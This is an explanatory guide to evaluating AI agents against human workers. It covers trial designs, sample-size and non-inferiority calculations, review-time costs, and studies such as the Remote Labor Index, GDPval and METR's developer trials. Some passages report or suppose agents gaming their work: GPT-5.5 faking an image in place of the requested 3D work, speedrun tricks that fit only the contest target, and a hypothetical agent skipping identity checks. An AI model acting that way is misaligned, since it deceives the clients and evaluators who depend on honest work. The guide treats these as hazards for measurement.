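A clerk who must close 50 claims a day can tick the identity box without checking, or mark a difficult claim "awaiting documents" to get it out of the queue. People can also distort a measurement without breaking any rule. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticises METR's human baseline because the people in it could drop tasks that were going badly. METR reported in February 2026 that developers in another of its studies had skewed the result by holding back work they expected AI to speed up.

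A fair comparison therefore needs the same review of both sides. Suppose the agent passes 80% of cases and people pass 75%. If 16% of the agent's passes are invalid, its true figure is 67%, which seems worse than the people's unaudited 75%. But if more than about 10% of the people's passes are also invalid, their true figure is below 67% and the agent is ahead. The desk can check this by including clerks' files in the sample of records and by redoing clerks' claims as well as the agent's. Clerks leave less detailed records than agents do, so redoing their claims will probably reveal more than reading their records.

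The rules must also be the same for the agent and the clerks. If clerks may look up how a colleague settled a similar claim, the agent should be allowed to do so too. Even under the same rules, a shortcut can affect more claims when the agent takes it. If one of the desk's ten clerks skips identity checks, that affects about 1,000 claims a month, while an agent that decides every claim and learns the same shortcut could affect all 10,000.

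## Running the comparison with human workers

The hypothetical refund desk now has a written standard, a baseline for its clerks and a way to grade decisions. It still needs to set up the comparison so that a difference in error rates comes from who did the work, not from the season or the mix of claims. There are five main ways to do this, and the more reliable ones generally take more effort.

### Before and after

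The simplest design compares the clerks' error rate before the switch with the agent's error rate after it. Anything else that changed in between will look like an effect of the agent. Suppose the desk switches in January, when holiday returns raise the share of hard claims from 30% to 40%. The clerks would have got

0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 10% = 5.2%

of those claims wrong, instead of their usual 4.4%. An agent exactly as good as the clerks would therefore seem to have made things worse by 0.8 points.

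The desk can correct for this if some clerks carry on as before. Their error rate shows what would have happened anyway, and subtracting their change gives a *difference in differences*:

effect = (agent group after − agent group before) − (clerk group after − clerk group before)

If errors rise from 4.4% to 4.6% in the group that switches to the agent and from 4.4% to 5.2% in the group that stays with clerks, the agent reduced errors by 0.6 points (0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6), even though the error rate rose in the group that switched. This assumes that January would have affected both groups equally. When everyone has to switch on the same day, a before-and-after comparison is the best available, and several months of earlier figures will at least show how much the error rate normally varies.

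### Past records, matched to the agent's cases

An agent often starts with only part of the work, so the desk should compare it with the clerks' record on the same kinds of claim. Suppose the agent has decided 4,000 claims, 90% of them simple, and got 3% wrong. On that mix the clerks' past error rates give

0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 10% = 2.8%.

The clerks would therefore have done slightly better than the agent.

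Comparing driverless cars with human drivers requires the same kind of matching. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. To be comparable, the human figure should come from the same places and kinds of road, because a national crash rate would mix city streets with motorways and country roads. Reporting has to match too, because people don't report every minor crash. Past records are still the best available source for events this rare, since a trial with human drivers would take far too long to record enough crashes.

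Matching can use many characteristics at once. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, paired each chat that an AI agent had started with a similar one that a person had handled, using twelve characteristics of the chat, customer and worker. But matching can only use characteristics that were recorded, and it works poorly for groups that form after the work has begun. Chats in which the agent's customers became frustrated got much lower ratings than their matches, but some of those customers would have become frustrated with a person as well, and nothing recorded at the start identifies similar customers in the chats that people handled.

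### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent runs on live claims but its decisions have no effect. A clerk decides each claim as usual, without seeing the agent's answer, and the desk compares the two decisions afterwards. The agent and the clerk get the same claims in the same week, and the agent's mistakes don't harm customers. Shadow mode is therefore the best choice when nobody yet knows whether the agent is safe to use.

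The desk still has to grade both sets of decisions, because the clerks' decisions are not always right. Shadow mode can make an agent look worse than it is, because the agent can't ask the customer for a missing photo, as a clerk can. It can also make the agent look better than it is, because no money moves, so a fault in the payment step stays hidden.

### The same cases for both

The desk can instead give the agent and the clerks the same stored claims, with the same documents, and have someone grade the results without knowing who produced them. Differences between claims then affect both sides equally, so a paired test (explained with the comparison of agent versions) needs fewer claims to detect a given difference between the agent and the clerks. OpenAI's GDPval uses this design, which suits reports, drawings and other work that someone can finish from a written request.

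The false differences in this comparison come from how it is staged. Clerks may take more care during the test than on an ordinary day. A closed file may contain hints of the original decision, which help whoever notices them. A stored file also leaves out the work of getting a straight answer from the customer, which may be the hard part of a claim.

### Random assignment of live cases

In the strongest design, a computer randomly assigns each incoming claim to the agent or a clerk. With enough claims, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, such as how angry the customers are. The agent also does the whole job, with real payments and real replies. Random assignment is the best choice when there are plenty of claims and the desk can reverse a mistake. The desk can leave out claims that are too large to risk, or have a person check them first.

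A randomised trial can still produce a false difference if analysts drop cases afterwards. If the agent passes 300 of its claims to clerks, those 300 still count in the agent's group, because leaving them out would remove the hardest claims from one side only. This rule is called *intention to treat*. The result can also be distorted if graders can tell whether the agent or a clerk decided a claim, or if one group affects the other.

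### A live trial with job applicants

The recruitment company PSG Global Solutions ran a large trial of this kind in the Philippines from March to June 2025, to find out whether an AI voice agent could interview applicants for entry-level customer service jobs. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports that the company received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones. An AI agent interviewed 40,103 applicants, human recruiters were due to interview 13,557, and the remaining 13,396 could choose between the two. The main comparison leaves out the group that could choose, so it covers 53,660 applications, as noted in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment.

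The agent and the recruiters followed the same interview guide, and the agent disclosed at the start that it was an AI. Applicants then took a language and analytical test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

| Share of all applications assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
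| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

The difference in offer rates is 1.03 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.6. This is an intention-to-treat analysis, so the figures include failed interviews. In the transcripts, about 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7% ended because the agent had technical problems.

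Of the three outcomes, job offers are the weakest evidence. The recruiters knew whether the AI had conducted an interview, and in the human group they graded their own interviews. They scored the AI's interviews slightly higher, which could mean that those interviews were better or that recruiters judge their own more harshly. Starting a job and staying in it depend less on a recruiter's opinion, but a company that makes more offers will usually have more people start, even if its interviews are no better.

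Comparing people who had accepted an offer is more informative. Of these, 73.1% in the AI group started work, compared with 68.8% in the human group, and 60.1% compared with 56.5% were still employed a month later. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* says the second difference is among people who had started the job, but it is among everyone who had accepted an offer. Of those who started, about 82% in both groups stayed for the month (2,172 of 2,653 in the AI group and 626 of 763 in the human group). The gain therefore came from more offers and more people starting work, not from new staff staying longer.

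Speed may explain part of this, because the AI interviews took place much sooner and applicants in this industry often apply to several recruiters at once. The trial measured the effect of the whole change, including faster scheduling, which is what the company needed for its decision. The result doesn't show that the agent asks better questions, but the transcripts provide some evidence that it does, since the AI covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview and the recruiters covered 5.5.

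The applicants who could choose between the AI and a person show why random assignment mattered. Of those who chose, 78% picked the AI, and they scored lower on both tests than those who picked a person (3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 for language, and 47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 for analysis). If the company had let everyone choose and then compared the results, it would have mistaken this difference between applicants for an effect of the AI.

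Only 15% of the company's recruiters who were surveyed had predicted a higher offer rate with AI. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the people hired through AI interviews were no less productive. The trial covered short, structured interviews for one kind of job, and Jabarian told Chicago Booth that voice AI is probably best suited to such high-volume roles for now. People made every hiring decision, so the trial did not test how well an AI would make them.

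### Assigning workers instead of cases

Alibaba's trial in August 2024 randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to two groups. 302 of them supervised an agent that handled their standard chats, while the other 345 handled all their chats themselves. Both groups received chats that were too unusual for the agent, and these made up 94% of all chats.

Wang and colleagues found that standard chats were 16.8% shorter in the group with the agent, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. There was no significant change in how often customers came back within a week with the same problem. Workers who supervised the agent also had more attention for the unusual chats it didn't handle, which became 1.8% shorter and got ratings 0.09 points higher.

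This spillover is a good reason to randomise workers rather than chats. If Alibaba had split each worker's standard chats between the agent and the worker, the human chats would have come from workers with a lighter load because of the agent. Those chats might have been better than normal human chats, which would have made the agent look worse than it was.

The drawback of randomising workers is a smaller effective sample. The trial covered 680,676 chats, but its precision depends heavily on the number of workers, because chats by the same person resemble one another. The hypothetical desk has only ten clerks. If both specialists landed in the same group by chance, the resulting difference between groups could easily outweigh any effect of the agent. The desk should therefore randomise claims and watch for spillover in the clerks' work.

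Alibaba's agent dates from 2024, so the ratings are a poor guide to current agents. The trial is more useful for its choice of measures, because the agent would have seemed a success judged only by chat length and a failure judged only by ratings.

### How many cases a trial needs

A trial that is too small will usually miss a real difference. *Power* is the chance that a trial detects a difference of a given size, and 80% is a common target. For two groups of equal size with true error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cases needed in each group is about

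*n* = 7.85 × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / ( *p*₁ − *p*₂ )²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the usual 95% confidence level and 0.84 from the 80% power. To tell a 4% error rate from 6%, the calculation is

7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0564) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,860 cases per group.

| True error rates | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| 4% and 8% | 550 |
| 4% and 6% | 1,860 |
| 4.4% and 3% | 2,850 |
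| 4% and 5% | 6,740 |

The third row shows the invented desk's situation, where clerks make wrong decisions on 4.4% of claims and an agent on 3%. With samples of 400, the desk would have only about an 18% chance of finding a significant difference, even though the agent would prevent 140 wrong decisions a month. Comparing rates of serious errors requires even larger samples. Distinguishing a rate of 10 per 10,000 claims from a rate of 40 per 10,000 takes roughly 4,300 claims per group.

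In under three weeks, the desk receives enough claims for a trial with 2,850 per group. Grading is harder, because someone has to check all 5,700 decisions. An automated grader can reduce that work, but only if the desk corrects for the grader's mistakes in each group.

The desk should also fix the number of cases in advance. If there is no real difference, a manager who checks the results every day and stops at the first significant difference will still find one much more than 5% of the time.

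### Showing that the agent is no worse

Many organisations would accept an agent that is only as good as their staff, since it may be faster or cheaper. A small trial that finds no significant difference between the two does not show that they are equal, because small trials rarely find a significant difference even when there is a real one.

A *non-inferiority test* asks a more useful question: is the agent worse by more than an agreed margin? The desk first decides how much worse would still be acceptable, say one percentage point, or 100 extra wrong decisions a month. It then calculates the 95% confidence interval for the agent's error rate minus the clerks' error rate. If the top of that interval is below one point, the agent is *non-inferior*. Three invented trials show how the two questions can have different answers:

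| Claims per group | Clerks' error rate | Agent's error rate | Difference in points (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.0 (−2.9 to +2.9) | No | No |
| 4,000 | 4.4% | 4.3% | −0.1 (−1.0 to +0.8) | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 4.4% | 4.9% | +0.5 (+0.1 to +0.9) | Yes, the agent is worse | Yes |

In the first trial, the agent and the clerks had the same error rate, but the agent could still be making 290 more mistakes a month than the clerks. In the third, the agent was definitely worse, but by less than the desk had agreed to accept.

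Wang and colleagues found no significant change in repeat contacts at Alibaba and concluded that the agent does not materially affect whether customers get their problems solved. That conclusion needs a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any change that would matter, which a non-significant result alone doesn't provide.

The margin largely determines the size of the trial. If the agent and the clerks both have a true error rate of 4.4%, showing non-inferiority with 80% power takes about 6,600 claims per group for a one-point margin and 1,650 for a two-point margin. This makes it tempting to set a wide margin, or to set it after seeing the results.

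*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) applied the test to Javo, an AI sales agent. On 20 websites with staffed live chat, a computer randomly assigned visitors to Javo or to the site's own sales staff. Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26% of those assigned to Javo and 11.20% of those assigned to staff went on to buy, book or become a serious lead. Javo's rate was 0.5% higher in relative terms, with a confidence interval from 5.0% lower to 6.0% higher. The plan allowed a shortfall of up to 10%, so Javo was non-inferior to the staff, but it was not significantly better.

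The paper's plan sets a margin of 10%, but its results section uses 7%. Javo passes with either, but readers should not have to work that out, and registering the margin publicly before the trial would have settled which one applied. The comparison also covers only visitors who started a chat, and those who chat with an AI may differ from those who chat with a person. Across all the sites in the wider study, 8.1% of visitors offered Javo started a chat, compared with 5.8% of those offered a person.

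Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and the paper does not claim to have had an independent statistical review. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent and by 16.9% compared with an agent using GPT-5.2. These figures imply that sites earned about 6% less per visitor with the GPT-5.2 agent than with no agent, which is surprising. The paper is a useful example of the method, but its result needs confirmation from someone without a stake in it.

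### The Remote Labor Index

Few organisations can run a trial across many kinds of work, but public tests can partly substitute for one. The best known is the Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI. It contains 240 projects, most of them paid jobs that freelancers had already completed (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The projects include product designs, building plans, animations, games and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

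The agent gets the client's original brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics first, but found that work could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards.

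The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 projects out of 240. Many failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. In June 2026, *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) reported that the best score had barely moved, at 4.17%. (This is the same test, although Dunham calls it a new Scale AI benchmark.) Soon afterwards, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 (about 99 projects) and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

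The rise from 6 projects to 99 is too large to be sampling error, but better models explain only part of it. For its mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety also gave agents a better harness, with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work until it was good enough. The scores therefore compare versions of the whole agent, including its harness.

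The index also doesn't measure how often people fail. The researchers included one piece of successful human work for each project, so people score 100% by definition. If the same clients had hired a second freelancer for each job, some of that work would have failed too. An automation rate of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that agents succeed 41.3% as often as freelancers.

The evaluators also know which work is the freelancer's, so the judging is not blind. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time in 2025, but so few projects passed that they would have agreed about 95% of the time by chance.

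Human judges are still better than automated ones. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until it matched human verdicts on older models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one project GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show. The automated judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help people choose between agents, but its scores were too high to show whether an agent is good enough.

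### Why the same model scores 6%, 26% and 85%

A test from the University of California, Berkeley, Agents' Last Exam, gives a different impression of how much work agents can do. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), it contains 1,490 assignments from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries, such as preparing a legal filing or designing a manufacturing part. The best agent in July 2026, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed 26.2% of them. GPT-5.5 has results on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval too:

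| Test | Work | What counts as success | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-specified assignments from 44 occupations | As good as an expert's work, or better | 84.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long assignments from 55 industries | A correct and complete result, with no partial credit | 26.2% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, many of them visual | A reasonable client would accept it in place of the freelancer's | 6.3% |

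The harness can't account for much of the gap between the last two scores, because both tests ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, though with different tools and budgets. The kind of work probably matters more. Many of the freelance projects require the agent to operate design or video software and notice what looks wrong, which agents were still poor at in mid-2026. The pass mark also matters, because without partial credit a single mistake is enough to fail an assignment, and long assignments leave more room for mistakes. On the hardest assignments in the Berkeley test, GPT-5.5 passed 8.6%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed none.

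All three tests leave out a lot of ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index, for example, excludes jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Staff on a refund desk spend much of their time talking to customers, so an agent could fail most freelance design projects and still handle refunds well, or complete most of the projects and handle refunds badly.

The time a job takes people isn't a reliable guide to whether an agent can do it, either. In software, agents tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and METR's time horizons depend on this pattern. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern on the Remote Labor Index. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

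## Counting time and cost, including human review

Checking an agent's work can use up much of the time the agent saves. An agent may write a report in five minutes, but an expert may then spend two hours checking it. Published comparisons often leave out this checking time. Wang, Shao and colleagues, for example, did not count it when they found a time saving of 88.3%.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much human review reduces the time GPT-5 saves on GDPval tasks. Experts took 404 minutes per task on average and GPT-5 took about 4.5, so GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, but that comparison leaves out the time people spend checking its work.

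### One try, then do it yourself

Suppose an expert asks the agent for a piece of work, reviews it, and uses it if it is good enough. If it isn't, the expert does the whole task from scratch. The agent's attempt and the review take time in every case, but the expert's own work takes time only after a rejection. If *w* is the chance that the expert accepts the agent's work,

expected time = agent time + review time + (1 − *w*) × human time.

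Patwardhan and colleagues' experts took 109 minutes on average to review a task they had not graded before. With GPT-5's win rate of 39% as *w*, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

The expert is therefore 404 / 360 ≈ 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it, and saves 44 minutes on a task that would otherwise take nearly seven hours.

Trying the agent saves time only if *w* × human time is greater than the time for the attempt and the review. The break-even acceptance rate is therefore

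*w* = (4.5 + 109) / 404 ≈ 28%.

GPT-4o's win rate was only 12.5%, so an expert who tried it first would have needed about 15% longer than one who ignored it. Higher acceptance rates give these results, with the other times unchanged:

| Share of work accepted | Expected time (minutes) | Speed compared with an expert alone |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 404 | 1.0 times |
| 39% | 360 | 1.12 times |
| 74% | 219 | 1.8 times |
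| 80% | 194 | 2.1 times |
| 100% | 113.5 | 3.6 times |

The 74% is roughly the top score on Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 poster. Even if the agent's work were always accepted, the expert would be only 3.6 times as fast, because review takes up 96% of the remaining time. If 80% of the work is accepted, making the agent instant would cut the expected time from 194 minutes to 190, while halving the review time would cut it to 140. An office with a good agent should therefore make the agent's work easier to check, for example by having it cite the source of every figure.

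The same formula applies to cost. An expert's work cost $361 per task, a review $86 and GPT-5's attempt less than a dollar. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper before counting review and 1.18 times cheaper after counting it. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated these ratios only for OpenAI's models, because they could not get comparable time and cost data for the others.

### Trying more than once

The expert could also ask the agent for another attempt after a rejection. A second try happens with probability 1 − *w*, a third with probability (1 − *w*)², and so on, and the expert does the task only if all *n* tries fail. Adding up these chances gives

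expected time = (agent time + review time) × [1 − (1 − *w*)^*n*] / *w* + (1 − *w*)^*n* × human time.

With GPT-5's figures, the expected time is 333 minutes with two tries and 317 with three. If the expert never gives up, the last term disappears and the expected time is 113.5 / 0.39 ≈ 291 minutes, or 1.39 times as fast as working alone. Repeated tries save time only if *w* is above the same 28% break-even rate, because each try takes 113.5 minutes and has a chance *w* of saving 404. With GPT-4o, an expert who kept trying would need an average of eight tries and nearly 15 hours.

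This calculation gives every try the same chance of success, but agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Suppose GPT-5's 39% came from always succeeding on 39% of tasks and never on the rest. A second try would then never help and would raise the expected time from 360 minutes to 429, longer than the expert needs alone. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that experts would improve their instructions after a failure and get quicker at reviewing, so later tries may go better than the formula predicts.

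An office should calculate the expected time separately for each kind of work and then average the results, because using overall averages can underestimate the time spent redoing work. GDPval's win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell as tasks got longer. Suppose an office accepts an agent's work on 60% of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks, with equal numbers of each. On average, it rejects 60% of the work and a task takes six hours, which gives 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 hours of redoing per task. The true figure is (0.4 × 2 + 0.8 × 10) / 2 = 4.4 hours, because the long tasks fail more often.

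### What counts as accepted

Patwardhan and colleagues define *w* as how often experts rated the model's work better than the human's, which would leave out ties. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* gives GPT-5 a score of 38.8% for "wins or ties", almost the same as the 39.0% in the formula, so *w* very probably includes ties. Including them is reasonable, since work as good as an expert's should pass a review. If the expert also rejected ties, and ties made up at least 11 of the 39 points, GPT-5's small advantage would disappear.

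Matching an expert is also a stricter standard than many offices apply. The experts' ratings of GPT-5's losses suggest that at least 82% of its work was usable. An office that accepted all the usable work would be about 2.2 times as fast, rather than 1.12 times. Which standard an office applies therefore changes the result far more than how ties are treated.

### What the formulas leave out

Patwardhan and colleagues note that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. At 39% acceptance, GPT-5 saves about $54 per task. A 1% chance of a mistake that costs $5,400 would cancel the saving, unless experts working alone make such mistakes just as often. The formulas also leave out errors by the reviewer, who in practice will sometimes accept bad work.

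They also leave out the review of human work, although a supervisor often checks an employee's report. If every human report also needed a 109-minute review, the expert's route would take 513 minutes and the agent's route 426, so the agent's advantage would grow from 1.12 to 1.20 times.

Fixing rejected work instead of redoing it could save more time. An expert who finds one wrong table in a report will usually correct the table, not start again. If fixing rejected work took half as long as doing the task, the expected time with GPT-5 would fall to 237 minutes, which is 1.7 times as fast as working without it. The agent would then save time even if the expert never accepted its work unchanged. But fixing can take longer than starting again, so an office should measure how long its fixes take.

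GDPval's review time is only an estimate of how long review would take in an ordinary office. Its graders had to learn about an unfamiliar task and compare several pieces of work, while a manager who assigned the task already knows what it requires. But a manager who has to sign a report may check it more carefully than a grader would.

The invented refund desk shows how review can take up most of the staff time in routine work as well. A clerk there decides about 50 claims in an eight-hour day, or one every 9.6 minutes, so 10,000 claims take 1,600 hours. If checking each of the agent's decisions takes 4 minutes and 3% of them are wrong, checking every claim takes 667 hours and redoing the 300 wrong ones takes 48, for a total of 715. (The agent's running time doesn't matter here, because nobody waits for it.) The desk saves more than half its staff time, but it spends 2.2 hours on checking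 for each error it catches, even if the reviewers miss nothing. That much checking may be worthwhile to catch a large refund to the wrong person, but hardly to catch a refund that is two dollars short.

### The expenditure horizon

Some work, such as making a program faster, has no fixed end point, so a manager needs to know how much improvement the money will buy. For such work, METR (2026) proposed the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones, because they tend to find the easy improvements quickly and then run out, while people keep finding more.

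METR estimated how much human work goes into improvements on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of them and used a language model's estimates of the work behind each record. It concluded that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

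Six models then worked alone from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for running the model and its experiments. METR reran the resulting programs to check the gains. Those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, so their horizon was $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, and its final program was about 1.5% faster, a gain that would have cost people about $3,750 to achieve.

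The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR may have underestimated the human cost, because its estimate leaves out earlier research that contributors drew on and much of the time they spent discussing ideas. The agents' costs were probably higher than necessary, because they ran many inefficient experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the spending in most runs. METR expects that cheaper experiments would not change the horizons much. The horizons also include improvements that the project would reject. The project's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping, and some of the rest were tricks that worked only for the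 contest's exact target.

A manager shouldn't treat the horizon as the amount to spend on an agent, because people would achieve just as much for that money. Suppose an agent's improvement, in percent, is the square root of its spending in thousands of dollars, and people charge $2,500 per 1%. The horizon is $6,250, where both achieve 2.5%. But the agent achieves its first 1.25% for about $1,560, while people would charge $3,125. Beyond that point each dollar buys more improvement from people, so the manager should switch to them and keep the saving of about $1,560. METR calls this amount the *cost saving* and considers it a somewhat better guide to an agent's economic value than the horizon, but harder to estimate.

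The horizon covers agents working alone, but people and agents working together may do better than either alone. The horizon is also undefined if an agent beats people at every budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...* notes that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the dollar figures are already dated.

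### Old tasks, new tasks and value

When AI makes some tasks quicker, people do more of them, so it is unclear what "twice as productive" means. METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of the gain. The gain on *old tasks* is how much faster AI makes the work people did before they had it. The gain on *new tasks* is how much faster AI makes the work they do now. The gain *in value* is how much more their work is worth with AI.

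METR gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight code changes.

- For the old tasks, the time falls from 8 hours to 6, a gain of 8 / 6 − 1 = 33%.
- The new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI and now take 8, a gain of 12 / 8 − 1 = 50%.
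- The gain in value lies between these. If value is the square root of documents × changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The gain on old tasks understates the gain in value because it ignores the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. The gain on new tasks is too high because it counts the full time saved on work that was not worth doing when it took longer. The gap between the two widens as AI gets faster. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, METR's three figures become 67% for old tasks, 124% for value and 200% for new tasks.

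*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves this ordering for people who divide their time to get the most value, assuming that doubling every kind of output doubles the value. The order can change for real workers, who may misjudge where AI helps them or spend time learning a tool that will help them later.

The gain on new tasks is most misleading for what METR calls *Cadillac tasks*, which people do only because AI has reduced the time they take. Suppose the manager of the invented refund desk asks an agent for a monthly report that would take a person 30 hours, then spends one hour on it. The calculated gain is 29 hours, but the report may be worth only slightly more than the hour it now takes, since nobody had thought it worth 30 hours before.

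Workers' own estimates show a similar gap between speed and value. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know how unreliable such estimates have been, reported the smallest gains in value.

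METR (2026) also tried work records, using 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code. A language model estimated how long an engineer would have needed without AI, and METR divided this by the time people had actually spent. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the true gain. The transcripts leave out meetings and other work done without the agent. Someone who codes for four hours at four times the usual speed and spends four hours in meetings gets through (16 + 4) / 8 = 2.5 times as much work as usual. The transcripts also include work that people would not have done without AI, which made up 3.5 of the eight code changes that one person reviewed.

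### METR's trials with software developers

With a randomised trial, evaluators don't have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) describes the best-known one. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they knew well. A computer then decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Because the developers chose the tasks before the random assignment, being allowed to use AI could not lead them to add easy ones.

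Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to take 24% less time, and afterwards they still believed they had taken 20% less. The result is dated, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Becker and colleagues warned that it might not hold for other settings or later models. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still a good reason to measure time instead of asking developers to estimate it.

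METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had also been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the estimates unreliable.

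The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has two tasks like that, plus eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer submits only the two-hour tasks, the measured saving is 10%.

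METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

Parallel work made the time records unreliable too. A developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. If both tasks take an hour and the developer records an hour for each, the records show two hours of work when only one has passed. In the transcript study, METR avoided this by counting each ten-minute period only once, however many agents were running. The person in that study with the largest time saving ran more than two agents at once on average, so a trial that times single tasks may miss much of the benefit.

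METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial found, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. It is considering shorter trials with better pay, trials with fixed tasks, and trials that assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI. The last design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more developers might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise.

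An employer has an advantage over METR here, because employees at a refund desk don't choose which claims arrive. The invented desk could randomly choose which shifts clerks work with the agent and which they work without it, and have a computer hand out the claims. It could then count correctly decided claims per paid hour over the whole shift, so that parallel work would not distort the result. The paid hours should include all the time clerks spend instructing the agent and checking and correcting its decisions, even when some of that work happens on a later shift.

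## Comparing a new version of an agent with the old one

An organisation that uses an agent will soon have to decide whether to change it, because better models appear every few months and someone will want to reword the instructions even sooner. In the survey that Marshall reports, 47% of respondents said their company had changed the model inside a live application in the past year. Of those, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost no effort.

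Comparing two versions of an agent is in one way easier than comparing an agent with people, because both versions can attempt the same cases as often as the tester likes. But the two versions often differ only slightly, and chance alone can easily produce larger differences.

### Recording the version

The log entry for every case should identify the version of the agent that handled it. A version includes the exact release of the model, the full text of the instructions, the tools, the data sources (including the edition of the refund policy), the settings and the release of the harness. The invented desk can store all of this once as version 14 and write "14" beside each claim. If someone changes even one word of the instructions, the next claim should be logged under version 15.

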